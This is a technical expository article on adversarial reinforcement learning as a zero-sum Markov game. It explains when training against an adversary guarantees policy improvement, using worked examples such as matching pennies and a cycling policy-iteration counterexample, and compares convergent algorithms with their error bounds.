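# Adversarial training of control policies as a zero-sum game, and when it guarantees policy improvement

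## The game between defender and adversary, and what counts as improvement

Adversarial training is a method for making control policies robust. A control policy is a rule that maps what a machine observes to an action, such as joint torques for a walking robot, steering for a car, or a move for a Go program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible in one environment, usually a simulator. Adversarial training adds a second policy, the adversary, which learns to disturb the first, the defender. The adversary's reward is the defender's reward with the sign reversed. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of this method, for simulated robots.

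Papers describe this kind of training as a two-player zero-sum game because one side's gain is the other side's loss. Many rely on theorems about such games to claim that training converges or that the policy is guaranteed to improve. These theorems hold only under certain conditions, and "improve" can mean several things that do not always occur together.

### The game

The standard model is the discounted zero-sum Markov game. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit the model to a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, build it from six ingredients:

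- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A for the defender;
- a set of actions B for the adversary;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a, b), which gives the probability of each next state s′;
- a reward r(s, a, b);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1.

At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. The defender receives r, the adversary receives −r, and the game moves to a new state. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, so if rewards are between 0 and 1, the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). Some papers, such as *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026), write the same game with costs instead of rewards. The defender then minimises, and the inequalities below are reversed.

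A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. The defender's policy is μ and the adversary's is ν. The return V(μ, ν) is the defender's expected discounted sum of rewards when the two players use these policies and the starting state is drawn from a given distribution.

The definition leaves open what the adversary's action b represents. In the robot experiments of Pinto and colleagues, b is a physical force, applied for example to the foot of a one-legged hopper or to the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah". The same paper treats simulator errors as forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles an extra push at the contact points, against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that a policy that withstands every push should also withstand the modelling error. In driving, the adversary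 can control the surrounding traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes such an adversary as changing the transition rule, because for the defender the other cars are part of the environment. In a contest such as Go, b is the opponent's move.

Designers also have to choose the threat set N, which contains the disturbances or opposing policies the adversary may use. In Pinto and colleagues' method, the main setting is the adversary's maximum force. At zero force, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Very large forces make learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the defender from completing the task, so the defender has nothing to learn.

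A separate condition is that the adversary's reward must be the negative of the defender's. In driving research, the adversary has often been rewarded only for collisions, while the defender's reward also counts progress and comfort, so the two rewards do not sum to zero. Such an adversary may miss the disturbance that lowers the defender's reward most, such as one that leaves the car stalled at a junction, and the results in the next part do not apply to it.

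Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces a single-agent problem in which the opponent is part of the environment. An optimal policy for that problem is called a best response. A computer can find one exactly in a small game, but not in a large game such as Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points according to *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020). In large games, practitioners use function approximation, in which a parametric model such as a neural network replaces a table with one entry per state, and they accept whatever response the training finds.

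### The floor at equilibrium

The defender's worst-case return is its return against the most damaging adversary in the threat set, or min_ν V(μ, ν), with ν ranging over N. A designer who wants robustness would like the policy that makes this number as high as possible. The resulting quantity is the max-min. Reversing the order gives the min-max, in which the adversary commits first and the defender replies. The two always stand in this relation:

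max_μ min_ν V(μ, ν) ≤ min_ν max_μ V(μ, ν)

The inequality holds because, for any pair μ′ and ν′, V(μ′, ν′) is at least the worst case of μ′ and at most the best that any defender can do against ν′. The left-hand side is the largest such lower bound over all μ′, and the right-hand side is the smallest such upper bound over all ν′, so the left cannot exceed the right. This means it never helps to commit first. Deploying a controller commits the defender to it, so the left-hand side is the one that matters for robustness.

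The max-min and min-max can differ in matching pennies, a textbook game with one state and one round. Each player shows heads or tails, and the defender wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If neither player can randomise, whoever commits first loses, so the max-min is −1 and the min-max is +1. If both can randomise, a defender who shows heads with probability p earns an average of 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. Its worst-case return is therefore −|2p − 1|, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0. By symmetry, the adversary can also hold the defender to 0, so the max-min and min-max are both 0, and this shared number is called the value of the game.

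When the two sides agree and both players can attain them, there is an equilibrium: a pair (μ⋆, ν⋆) from which neither player gains by changing alone. Authors also call it a saddle point, after the inequality that defines it:

V(μ, ν⋆) ≤ V(μ⋆, ν⋆) ≤ V(μ⋆, ν), for every defender policy μ and every ν in N

The middle term is the value. The right-hand half of the inequality guarantees that the defender μ⋆ earns at least the value against any adversary in the threat set, which is what authors mean when they call an equilibrium policy robust. The left-hand half shows that no other defender has a higher worst-case return. The worst-case return of any defender μ is at most V(μ, ν⋆), since ν⋆ is one of the adversaries it might meet, and V(μ, ν⋆) is at most the value.

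This argument assumes throughout that ν is in N, so the floor holds only against adversaries in the threat set. Suppose the adversary in matching pennies gains a third option that nobody considered in training, and that it gives the defender a payoff of −5 whichever side the defender shows. The half-and-half policy is still an equilibrium of the original game, with a floor of 0, but it earns −5 against the new option. Similarly, if a hopper is trained against pushes on the foot up to a permitted force, a stronger push on the foot or any push on the torso is outside the threat set. The robot may stay upright, but the saddle-point inequality gives no reason to expect it.

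Shapley's 1953 paper proved that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions. Recent work on robust adversarial reinforcement learning, such as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), still states the restriction to finite states and actions, but robots and cars have continuous ones.

Function approximation raises a further difficulty, since a network can represent only some policies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which is about models that grade reasoning steps, not about controllers, notes that an equilibrium among policies may not correspond to any single setting of the weights, and that gradient training may fail to find such a setting even if one exists. In matching pennies, for example, suppose that the defender's network can output only a definite action, as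 some methods for continuous control require, while the adversary can still randomise. The max-min drops to −1 and the min-max stays at 0, so this restricted game has no saddle point. The best payoff the defender can guarantee is one point below the value of the original game.

### Exploitability

A defender's exploitability is the value of the game, which is the best worst-case return any policy can guarantee, minus the worst-case return of the defender's own policy. In matching pennies, the half-and-half policy has exploitability 0, and always showing heads has exploitability 1. Definitions vary between papers. Timbers and colleagues average the two players' shortfalls. Others add them, and the "duality gap" in Li's paper is the largest such sum over all starting states. A published figure may therefore be twice the defender's own shortfall, or may combine a strong defender's small shortfall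 with a weak adversary's large one.

Measuring exploitability requires a best response, which is hard to compute in large games. A learned adversary does at most as much damage as the true best response, so a worst-case return measured with one is an optimistic estimate, and the error can be substantial. Timbers and colleagues tested this in Leduc poker, a miniature card game where the exact best response can be computed. They attacked a player that chose at random, whose exact exploitability, totaled over both seats, was 4.74. Their search found 4.72 when it stored its values in a table and 4.07, or about 86%, when it used a neural network. In a much larger form of two-player poker, a player that always calls loses 2.33 big blinds per game to a best response (the big blind is the larger of the game's two forced bets). The network-based attack found only 1.61, or 69%, while a simple hand-built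 poker search found 99%.

Results between two particular players are an even poorer guide. The same study trained a Leduc player with a standard reinforcement learning method for 100,000 episodes. The player's total exploitability was 4.78, marginally worse than playing at random, although its average loss of 0.72 per game to a strong opponent might suggest it was only mediocre.

### Four claims of improvement

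With these definitions in hand, it is possible to separate four claims that papers on adversarial training describe as improvement:

1. Current-opponent improvement: the defender's return rises against the adversary it is training with now.
2. Monotone worst-case improvement: the defender's worst-case return over the whole threat set never falls from one update to the next.
3. Convergence: the policies approach an equilibrium, either in the sense that the latest pair does so or in the weaker sense that an average over all past policies does.
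4. A deployment or baseline guarantee: training raises a proven lower bound on the return in the conditions of use, or yields a policy that provably does at least as well as some existing one.

Current-opponent improvement is the easiest kind to obtain, because any successful update of the defender against a fixed adversary produces it. It is also what a training curve displays. Alternating training updates one player while holding the other fixed, then swaps them, so it produces this improvement in every defender phase. Matching pennies shows that this improvement may imply little else. Suppose both coins start on heads, and each player in turn switches to a best response to the other's latest choice.

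| Update | Defender shows | Adversary shows | Defender's return | Defender's worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Heads | Heads | +1 | −1 |
| Adversary responds | Heads | Tails | −1 | −1 |
| Defender responds | Tails | Tails | +1 | −1 |
| Adversary responds | Tails | Heads | −1 | −1 |
| Defender responds | Heads | Heads | +1 | −1 |

The last row repeats the first, so the cycle continues for as long as training does. Each defender update raises the return from −1 to +1, the largest gain the game allows. A researcher who recorded the return only at the end of each defender phase would see a constant +1, which is better than the value of the game. Yet the defender's exploitability is 1 throughout, because a policy that always shows one side loses to an adversary that shows the other.

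The equilibrium requires the defender to randomise, but the best response to an opponent who always shows one side is to show that side every time. Even if the adversary reached half-and-half, the defender would have no incentive to do the same, because every policy earns exactly 0 against it. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) calls this pattern a "best reply 2-cycle", because each player moves twice before the loop closes. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026), which covers zero-sum games among others, begins by observing that play of this kind frequently cycles without end.

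Practical training takes partial steps and uses policies with some randomness, so it won't necessarily repeat this exact loop. Still, *UACER* (2025), a paper on stabilizing robust adversarial training, attributes instability and convergence difficulties to the alternating procedure.

Current-opponent improvement can even coincide with a loss of robustness. Suppose the defender starts at the equilibrium, showing heads and tails with equal probability, and the adversary always shows heads. The defender's best response is to show heads every time. Switching to it raises the defender's return against this adversary from 0 to +1, which appears as progress on the training curve, but lowers its worst-case return from 0 to −1.

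Monotone worst-case improvement rules out that kind of step, but it still allows the worst-case return to stay constant, as it does in the table above. A useful guarantee of this type also needs either a strict increase or an argument that the policy ends up near the equilibrium.

An algorithm can converge to an equilibrium without improving its policies in every round. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an algorithm called double oracle, which keeps a list of strategies for each player. In every round, it solves the small game in which both players must choose from their lists, then adds each player's best response to that solution. A finite game has only finitely many strategies to add, so the procedure eventually stops, and it stops at an equilibrium. Before then, the policies can get worse from one round to the next, so a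 designer who runs out of computing time may be left with worse policies than those from an earlier round. In a game with three strategies per player, for example, total exploitability over both players rises from 2 in the first round to 4 in the second, because the small game leaves out a damaging reply that neither list contains yet.

McAleer and colleagues address this by letting the opponent use every strategy in the full game while the algorithm chooses the best mixture from a player's own list. In the same example, total exploitability then drops to 4/3. Exploitability never rises, because each player's mixture has the highest worst-case return available from its list, and adding strategies to the list cannot lower that maximum. This proof depends on exact solutions, so the guarantee no longer holds when they replace exact best responses with ones learned by reinforcement learning,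 although exploitability tended not to increase in their experiments.

The average of a defender's policies can converge even when the latest policy does not, so a convergence claim depends on which of the two it describes. In the matching pennies loop, the latest policy is always fully exploitable, but the defender shows heads half the time. The average of its policies is therefore exactly the equilibrium after an even number of defender updates, and has a worst-case return of −1/n after an odd number n.

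The average policy equals the equilibrium policy here partly by luck. If a match on heads instead pays the defender 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, alternating best responses go through the same loop and have the same half-and-half average, but the equilibrium defender now shows heads only one time in three. The value of the game is 1/3, while the averaged policy guarantees only 0. Averages converge reliably under a different rule, fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's whole history of play instead of its last move. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) cites Julia Robinson's 1951 proof that the averages then approach the set of equilibria in any finite zero-sum game.

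Guarantees for the average policy also have practical limits. Cen and Chi point out that such a guarantee leaves open whether the individual policies settle or cycle, and that averaging neural networks is intractable. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. The alternative is to store many past policies and pick one at random for each episode, which is feasible in a simulator but awkward in a vehicle. If the final network is deployed instead, a theorem showing that the average converges does not apply to it.

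The fourth claim is about the policy's return in deployment, after training. If deployment conditions lie inside the threat set, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the return in deployment, so raising the worst-case return raises the bound. Otherwise, the proof needs some measure of how far deployment conditions can differ from training conditions. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses this second approach. Its bound is the return in adversarial traffic minus a penalty for how far that traffic departs from a reference model. In both cases, a higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher return. For example, training could replace a policy that has a proven minimum of 10 and an actual return of 60 with one that has a proven minimum of 20 and an actual return of 40.

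An equilibrium policy does not necessarily beat the policy it replaces. In matching pennies, if the adversary always shows heads, a defender who also always shows heads earns +1 every round, while the equilibrium defender earns 0 on average. The equilibrium policy gives up that point to avoid losing one if the adversary switches to tails. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the adversary's most damaging choices occur in practice, which a zero-sum formulation does not specify. A guarantee of improvement over an existing policy therefore needs its own proof, which must explicitly include that policy's return.

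## Finite games with known rules

If a game has finitely many states and actions, and its rewards and transition probabilities are known, a table can hold every policy and every value, and the values can be computed exactly instead of estimated from trial runs. The strongest guarantees for adversarial training come from this setting, and several neural-network methods approximate algorithms first designed for it. Even with exact arithmetic, one of the two natural ways to alternate between defender and adversary can cycle forever.

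### Shapley's operator

Shapley's 1953 proof that an equilibrium exists also provides a way to compute it. The method turns a game of unlimited length into a collection of one-round games. It starts with a guess v(s) of how much the rest of the game is worth to the defender from each state s. If the players choose actions a and b in state s, the defender collects a reward now and, according to the guess, a discounted amount later:

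G(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. For each state, these numbers fill a table with one row per defender action and one column per adversary action. The table is a one-round game of the same type as matching pennies. A linear program, a standard optimisation routine, finds its value and an equilibrium mixture of actions for each player. Shapley's operator, T, replaces the guess for each state with the value of that state's table. Applying T repeatedly is called value iteration.

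Value iteration converges because T is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together by a fixed factor. Suppose two guesses differ by at most c in every state. The entries of the corresponding tables then differ by at most γc. The values of the tables also differ by at most γc, because the defender can play the best mixture for one table in the other, where its guaranteed payoff is at most γc lower. The same argument holds with the tables swapped. After one application of T, the two guesses are therefore at most γc apart.

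Because T is a contraction, it has exactly one fixed point, a guess v⋆ that T leaves unchanged. Each application of T multiplies the distance to v⋆ by at most the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 can take 688 applications.

The fixed point is also the value of the game. If the defender plays the best mixture for the tables built from v⋆, one round of play followed by a payoff of v⋆ is worth at least v⋆ against any adversary. Repeating this argument pushes the v⋆ term further into the future, where discounting makes it negligible, so the defender's full return is at least v⋆. By the same reasoning, the adversary can keep the defender's return to at most v⋆.

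### Two forms of policy iteration

Value iteration is slow when γ is close to 1, because each application of T adds only one more step of lookahead. Policy iteration, a standard method for single-agent problems, instead computes a policy's return over the whole future, then uses the result to choose a better policy. With two players, the evaluation also requires choosing which opponent to assume.

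Hoffman and Karp proposed one answer in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966). Their paper was about games that never end, whereas Shapley's games end with probability 1. (Discounting by γ has the same effect on the expected return as a chance of 1 − γ that the game ends after each step.) Other authors later adapted the algorithm to discounted games, where each round has two steps:

1. Evaluation: hold the defender's policy fixed, compute the adversary's best response to it, and record the defender's worst-case return from every state.
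2. Improvement: build each state's table with these worst-case returns as the guess, and make the defender's equilibrium mixture its new policy.

The equilibrium mixture for the adversary plays no further part, because the next evaluation computes a new best response.

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a version that needs less computation in 1969. It computes the current defender's value against the current adversary, builds the tables from that value, and uses both players' equilibrium mixtures as the next pair of policies. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, call this "naive policy iteration" and describe the robot-training method of Pinto and colleagues as a version of it with neural networks, since both methods evaluate the defender against the current adversary.

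The naive method is attractive because its evaluation step is simple. Once both policies are fixed, the values solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. Hoffman and Karp's evaluation step must instead solve a complete single-agent problem for the adversary. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) cites a result that the number of these problems can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

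### Why a full best response protects the worst case

Hoffman and Karp's method never lowers the defender's worst-case return in any state. To prove this, let W(μ) be the list of worst-case returns of a defender policy μ, with one entry per state. Let T_μ be the operator that looks one step ahead with the defender's policy fixed: the defender uses μ in each state's table, and the adversary picks the column that leaves the defender with the least. The proof uses four facts:

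- T_μ leaves W(μ) unchanged, because W(μ) already assumes the most damaging reply at every step.
- If one guess is at least as high as another in every state, it stays at least as high after both go through T_μ.
- T_μ is a contraction, by the same argument as for T, so repeated application takes any guess to W(μ).
- For any guess v, Tv is at least T_μ v, because T uses the defender's best mixture for each table. If μ′ is that best mixture, Tv equals T_μ′ v.

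Now let μ′ be the policy that the improvement step produces from W(μ). The first and last facts give

W(μ) = T_μ W(μ) ≤ T W(μ) = T_μ′ W(μ)

Applying T_μ′ repeatedly to both ends gives a sequence that never falls:

W(μ) ≤ T_μ′ W(μ) ≤ T_μ′ T_μ′ W(μ) ≤ … → W(μ′)

The new policy's worst-case return is therefore at least as high as the old one's from every starting state. If it is no higher anywhere, then T leaves W(μ) unchanged, so W(μ) must be v⋆ and the defender is already at equilibrium. By the same sequence, W(μ′) is at least T W(μ), so each round multiplies the defender's largest shortfall from v⋆ by at most γ, which is at least as fast as value iteration. This establishes two of the four claims above, monotone worst-case improvement and convergence, and it is the latest policy that converges, not an average.

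The first equality holds only if the adversary is a full best response. Suppose the evaluation uses some other adversary ν, and let U be the value of the pair (μ, ν). A better adversary could do more damage, so T_μ U ≤ U, which is the reverse of the inequality needed to guarantee improvement. As Winnicki and Srikant explain, the improvement step in the naive method maximises for one player and minimises for the other, so its result can be lower than the value it started from. The new defender may therefore be worse than the old one.

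Partial defender updates are safe as long as the adversary's response is complete. Suppose the defender moves only a fraction η of the way from μ to μ′ by mixing the two policies' action probabilities in each state. The adversary's best reply to the mixture can do no more damage than separate best replies to the two policies. One step of the worst case therefore gives at least (1 − η) W(μ) + η T W(μ), which is still at least W(μ), and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This result is the theoretical case for a double loop, in which the adversary trains almost to a best response before each defender update.

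Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, prove a similar result for games in which the adversary's action replaces the defender's with a fixed probability. Their main algorithm reverses the roles, so the defender computes a full best response and the adversary moves a fraction η of the way to its improved policy. Each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium value by at most 1 − η + γη, which is 0.999 when γ is 0.99 and η is 0.1. They note that convergence also holds when the adversary computes the full best response and the defender takes the partial step.

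The choice of which player computes a full best response still affects what happens before convergence. When the defender does, the highest return any defender can earn against the current adversary never rises, but the defender's own worst-case return may fall during training. A designer who may have to stop training early would therefore want the adversary to compute the full best response.

### A game in which the naive method cycles

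Ren and colleagues give a small game, which they credit to a 1978 paper by Van der Wal, in which the naive method never converges. Their defender minimises a cost, so the signs here are reversed. Choices matter in only one of the game's two states, where the defender chooses a1 or a2 and the adversary chooses u1 or u2. The other state effectively ends the game, because neither player earns anything there.

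| Actions | Reward now | Weight on the value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| a1, u1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| a1, u2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| a2, u1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| a2, u2 | 1 | 0.75 |

The discount factor is 0.75. The pair (a1, u2) has a lower weight, 0.75 × 1/3, because it ends the game with probability 2/3. This choice by the adversary gives the defender a large immediate reward but usually stops it from earning more.

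If the defender always plays a1, it earns 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 against u1 and 6/(1 − 0.25) = 8 against u2, so its worst-case return is 8. If it always plays a2, it earns 8 against u1 and 4 against u2, so its worst-case return is 4. The next table shows the one-round games for three guesses of the value of continuing.

| Guess | (a1, u1) | (a1, u2) | (a2, u1) | (a2, u2) | Equilibrium of the one-round game | Value after one use of T | Return if both players repeat that equilibrium forever |
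|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 | (a2, u2) | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | (a1, u1) | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | (a1, u2) | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the naive method starts with the pair (a1, u1), which is worth 12. The one-round game for 12 has its equilibrium at (a2, u2), which is worth 4. The one-round game for 4 has its equilibrium at (a1, u1), so the computed value alternates between 12 and 4 for as long as the method runs. Every second round replaces an optimal defender, whose worst-case return is 8, with one whose worst-case return is 4.

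Hoffman and Karp's method reaches the equilibrium from either policy. Starting from a2, it computes a worst-case return of 4, and the one-round game for 4 gives a1. The worst-case return of a1 is 8, and the one-round game for 8 gives a1 again, so the method stays there. If the defender starts by playing each action half the time, the worst-case return rises from 7 to 8 and stays at 8.

Repeatedly applying Shapley's operator in this game converges to the equilibrium value, 8. Starting from 12, it gives 10, 8.5 and 8.125. Starting from 4, it gives 6, 7.5 and 7.875. The naive method fails because it does not use these values. Instead, it takes the actions that solve the one-round game and computes what they would earn if both players repeated them forever. For a guess of 12, those actions are a2 and u2, which are the right choices for one round if the future is worth 12. Repeated forever, they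 earn 4, which is as far below the equilibrium value as 12 is above it. A contraction therefore guarantees that value iteration converges, but not that every scheme using the same one-round games to choose policies will converge.

Whether the naive method converges also depends on the starting guess. For any guess between 6 and 10, the one-round game has its equilibrium at (a1, u2), and the method reaches 8 in one round. A few successful runs are therefore weak evidence that the method converges in general.

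### Repairs and what they cost

In 1991, Filar and Tolwinski tried to repair the naive method by shortening its steps. The Bellman residual in each state is the difference between Tv and v, and it is zero in every state only when v is the value of the game. The naive method is equivalent to Newton's method for minimising the sum of the squared residuals, and Newton's method can overshoot. Filar and Tolwinski kept the direction of each step but tried shorter and shorter lengths until the sum fell enough. They claimed to have proved that this converges.

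*Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) shows that the algorithm does not always converge, confirming what Pérolat and colleagues suspected in 2016. The counterexample has three states, a discount factor of 0.6 and only one action for the defender. From state 1, the adversary can move the game to state 2, where the defender loses 0.5 per step forever, or to state 3, where the defender gains 0.5 per step forever. If the initial guess is zero everywhere, the two moves appear equally good, and the algorithm may select the move to state 3.

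The proposed step then lowers the guess for state 2 and raises the guess for state 3. After even a tiny step, state 2 is the better choice for the adversary, so the calculation behind the step no longer applies. For a step of length α, where 1 is the full Newton step, the sum of squared residuals rises by about 0.12α + 1.13α². No step length lowers the sum, so the search for a shorter step never ends. The original theorem assumed a different starting guess, but Badger and colleagues found a similar failure there too. The underlying problem is that the residual has kinks wherever a player's best action changes, but Filar and Tolwinski treated it as smooth in their proof.

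Winnicki and Srikant repair the naive method with lookahead. Before each improvement step, they apply Shapley's operator H − 1 times to the current guess. They then solve the one-round games and evaluate the resulting pair for m steps of play. The method converges geometrically to the value of the game if

γᴴ⁻¹ + 2(1 + γᵐ) γᴴ⁻¹/(1 − γ) < 1

Without using monotonicity, the proof bounds how much evaluating the wrong pair can increase the error, then requires enough applications of T to outweigh that increase. With a discount factor of 0.99, H must be at least 529 even if the evaluation is exact, which means 528 applications of T. Those applications alone would cut the error by a factor of about 200, but the theorem guarantees only that the complete round makes some progress. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the one-state game above, the condition requires eight applications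 of T per round, but two are enough to break the cycle between 12 and 4, because they bring either guess into the range between 6 and 10.

Winnicki and Srikant point out that practical systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, use tree search to look ahead. But their theorem assumes exact lookahead, which a sampled tree search only approximates.

Badger and colleagues take a different approach, called residual conditioned policy iteration. Each round takes a naive step and computes the largest residual of the new value. If up to m extra applications of T can bring this residual down to γ times the previous one, the algorithm applies them and keeps the result. Otherwise, it discards the naive step and applies T once to the old value. Each round therefore leaves a residual at most γ times the previous one, apart from a small allowance for numerical error. The worst-case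 computing time has the same order of growth as value iteration's.

In the one-state game, for example, the naive step would go from 12 to 4. The residual is 2 at both values, because T takes 12 to 10 and 4 to 6. With m set to 0, the algorithm rejects 4 and moves to 10. It reaches 8 by the third round.

This guarantee covers convergence, not monotone worst-case improvement. In the first round of that run, the improvement step still selects a2, so the worst-case return of a defender who began with a1 falls from 8 to 4 before it recovers. Value iteration has the same weakness. If training stops early, the largest residual still bounds how much either player could gain by changing policy alone. For a largest residual of x, the bound is 2γx/(1 − γ), which is 198x when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

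Badger and colleagues timed the algorithms on randomly generated games and on three types of robust planning problem, in which the adversary alters the transition probabilities within limits. This table gives median solution times in seconds for the random games and for inventory management. The small random games had 20 to 100 states and the large ones 200 to 1,000.

| Method | Games, small | Games, large | Inventory, small | Inventory, large |
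|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual conditioned (no limit on m) | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 84.8 |
| Naive | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 87.2 |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 86.9 |
| Hoffman and Karp | 0.5 | not run | 0.4 | not run |
| Winnicki and Srikant | 1.0 | not run | 0.8 | not run |
| Value iteration | 3.4 | 253.0 | 2.4 | 23,629.6 |

The new algorithm is as fast as the naive method and is guaranteed to converge. The abstract's claim that it is "several orders of magnitude" faster than other convergent algorithms is generous, since the largest median speed-up over value iteration is about 280-fold, on the large inventory problems. The median speed-up is about 110-fold on the large games, sixfold on large navigation problems and only twofold on large gambling problems. On the large inventory problems, the naive method sometimes got stuck in a cycle, but its median time looks normal because medians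 can hide occasional failures.

For a designer who wants the worst-case return never to fall, the relevant comparison is with Hoffman and Karp's method. On the small random games it took 0.5 seconds against 0.3, a modest increase for the stronger guarantee. On the small gambling problems it took 14.4 seconds, longer than the 8.7 seconds of value iteration. Badger and colleagues did not run it on the large problems because of their time limits, so its running time at that scale is unknown.

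### What errors do to the guarantee

Larger problems force both steps of Hoffman and Karp's method to become approximate. Suppose the estimate Ŵ of the defender's worst-case return is wrong by at most e in any state. Suppose also that the new policy μ′ falls short of the best mixture for the resulting tables by at most d. The inequality at the centre of the monotonicity proof then becomes

T_μ′ W(μ) ≥ T_μ′ Ŵ − γe ≥ T Ŵ − d − γe ≥ T W(μ) − d − 2γe ≥ W(μ) − (d + 2γe)

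The value error e enters twice, once when the estimate replaces the true worst-case return and once when the true return replaces the estimate. Each further application of T_μ′ adds a loss γ times as large as the one before. Summing these losses gives

W(μ′) ≥ W(μ) − (d + 2γe)/(1 − γ)

If the steps are exact, d and e are zero and the original guarantee holds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value error of 1 and an exact improvement step, the worst-case return can fall by 198 in one round.

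A fall of this size can happen even without an adversary. Suppose a machine can stop, after which it earns nothing, or keep running at a loss of 1.98 per step. Its current policy stops at once and earns 0. Now suppose the estimated value is 1 too high for the running state and 1 too low for the stopped state. Stopping appears to be worth 0 − 0.99 = −0.99, and running for one more step appears to be worth −1.98 + 0.99 = −0.99. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of running, the new policy runs forever and loses 1.98/0.01 = 198.

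When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, so a bound of 198 is uninformative. To guarantee that a round lowers the return by no more than 1, the value error would have to be below about 0.005, which is 0.005% of the maximum return. Neural-network training rarely provides a bound on the error in every state, let alone one this small.

Errors also accumulate over rounds. Each round still shrinks the defender's shortfall by a factor of γ, but can add as much as (d + 2γe)/(1 − γ). In the long run, the shortfall is at most (d + 2γe)/(1 − γ)². For d = 0, this agrees with a bound that Ren and colleagues take from a 1997 thesis by Patek, and it equals 19,800 when e = 1 and γ = 0.99.

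In 2015, Pérolat and colleagues analysed the same algorithm with errors in both steps. According to Winnicki and Srikant, the 2015 bound also tracks the errors from round to round, but leaves out the details of least-squares fitting, a common way to estimate values. It is therefore unclear whether the bound applies to the algorithm a practitioner would run. The approximate method still needs a separate approximate worst-case evaluation for every new defender.

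Winnicki and Srikant derive a bound on the long-run error of a lookahead method with linear function approximation. The error is at most the approximation error divided by 1 − κ, where κ is the factor by which each round is guaranteed to shrink the distance to equilibrium. If the lookahead is only just long enough to keep κ below 1, the bound is very large.

An undertrained adversary can make the worst-case estimate too high but never too low, so one of the two γe terms disappears. The largest possible fall is then (d + γe)/(1 − γ), or 99 in the example with e = 1. However, measuring e requires computing the true best response.

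The naive method in the one-state game can be read as an extreme case of undertraining. When the defender plays a1 and the adversary plays u1, the estimate is 12 but the true worst-case return is 8, so e is 4. The bound allows a fall of 12 in the next round, and the actual fall is 4. A partly trained adversary that played u2 more than a quarter of the time would have prevented this fall, because the estimate would drop below 10 and the defender would keep a1. A rough approximation to the best response is therefore good enough in this game, but the threshold depends on the game and is not visible during training.

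Ren and colleagues' method, smoothing policy iteration, deliberately approximates the worst case. It replaces the minimum over the adversary's actions with a soft minimum, a weighted average that favours the most damaging actions. The weights come from the adversary's current policy, and a parameter ρ controls how strongly the average favours those actions. In the one-state game with a half-and-half defender, the true worst-case return is 7, while the soft minimum is 7.62 for ρ = 1 and 7.06 for ρ = 20. Every estimate is too high, as with an undertrained adversary.

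Their proof that this error stays small has a gap. The error depends on the probability that the adversary gives to the most damaging action, but the published bound uses the probability of the adversary's most likely action instead. If the adversary always plays u1, the soft minimum ignores u2 for any ρ. The method then computes 12 for a1, moves to (a2, u2), computes 4, and repeats the naive cycle exactly.

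The paper's demonstration does not reveal this problem, because it starts the smoothed method from randomised policies and the naive method from the pair (a1, u1). From the same randomised start, the naive method computes a value of about 7.87 and reaches the equilibrium in one round. The paper tests a variant that avoids the gap by giving every adversary action an equal weight. For ρ = 10, the variant's estimate of 7.14 is slightly less accurate than the 7.12 from the adversary's own weights.

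Ren and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a simulated car that follows a curved path while an adversary disturbs its sideways velocity by up to 0.5 metres per second. Over five training runs, the smoothed method ended with an average return of −5.2 and a spread of 0.7 between runs. Training without an adversary gave −20.9. A version of Pinto and colleagues' method that differed from the smoothed one only in how it computed the value network's target averaged −280, with a spread of 380. The variant with equal weights did almost as well as the main method, at −5.4, but needed 54,000 iterations instead of 33,000 to reach a reasonable standard.

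These results fit the theory because evaluation against something closer to the worst case made training far more stable, but they do not show that the worst-case return improved from round to round. The separate robustness test used a fixed range of sideways disturbances, up to 0.3 metres per second, rather than an adversary trained against the finished policy.

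## Gradient training in finite games

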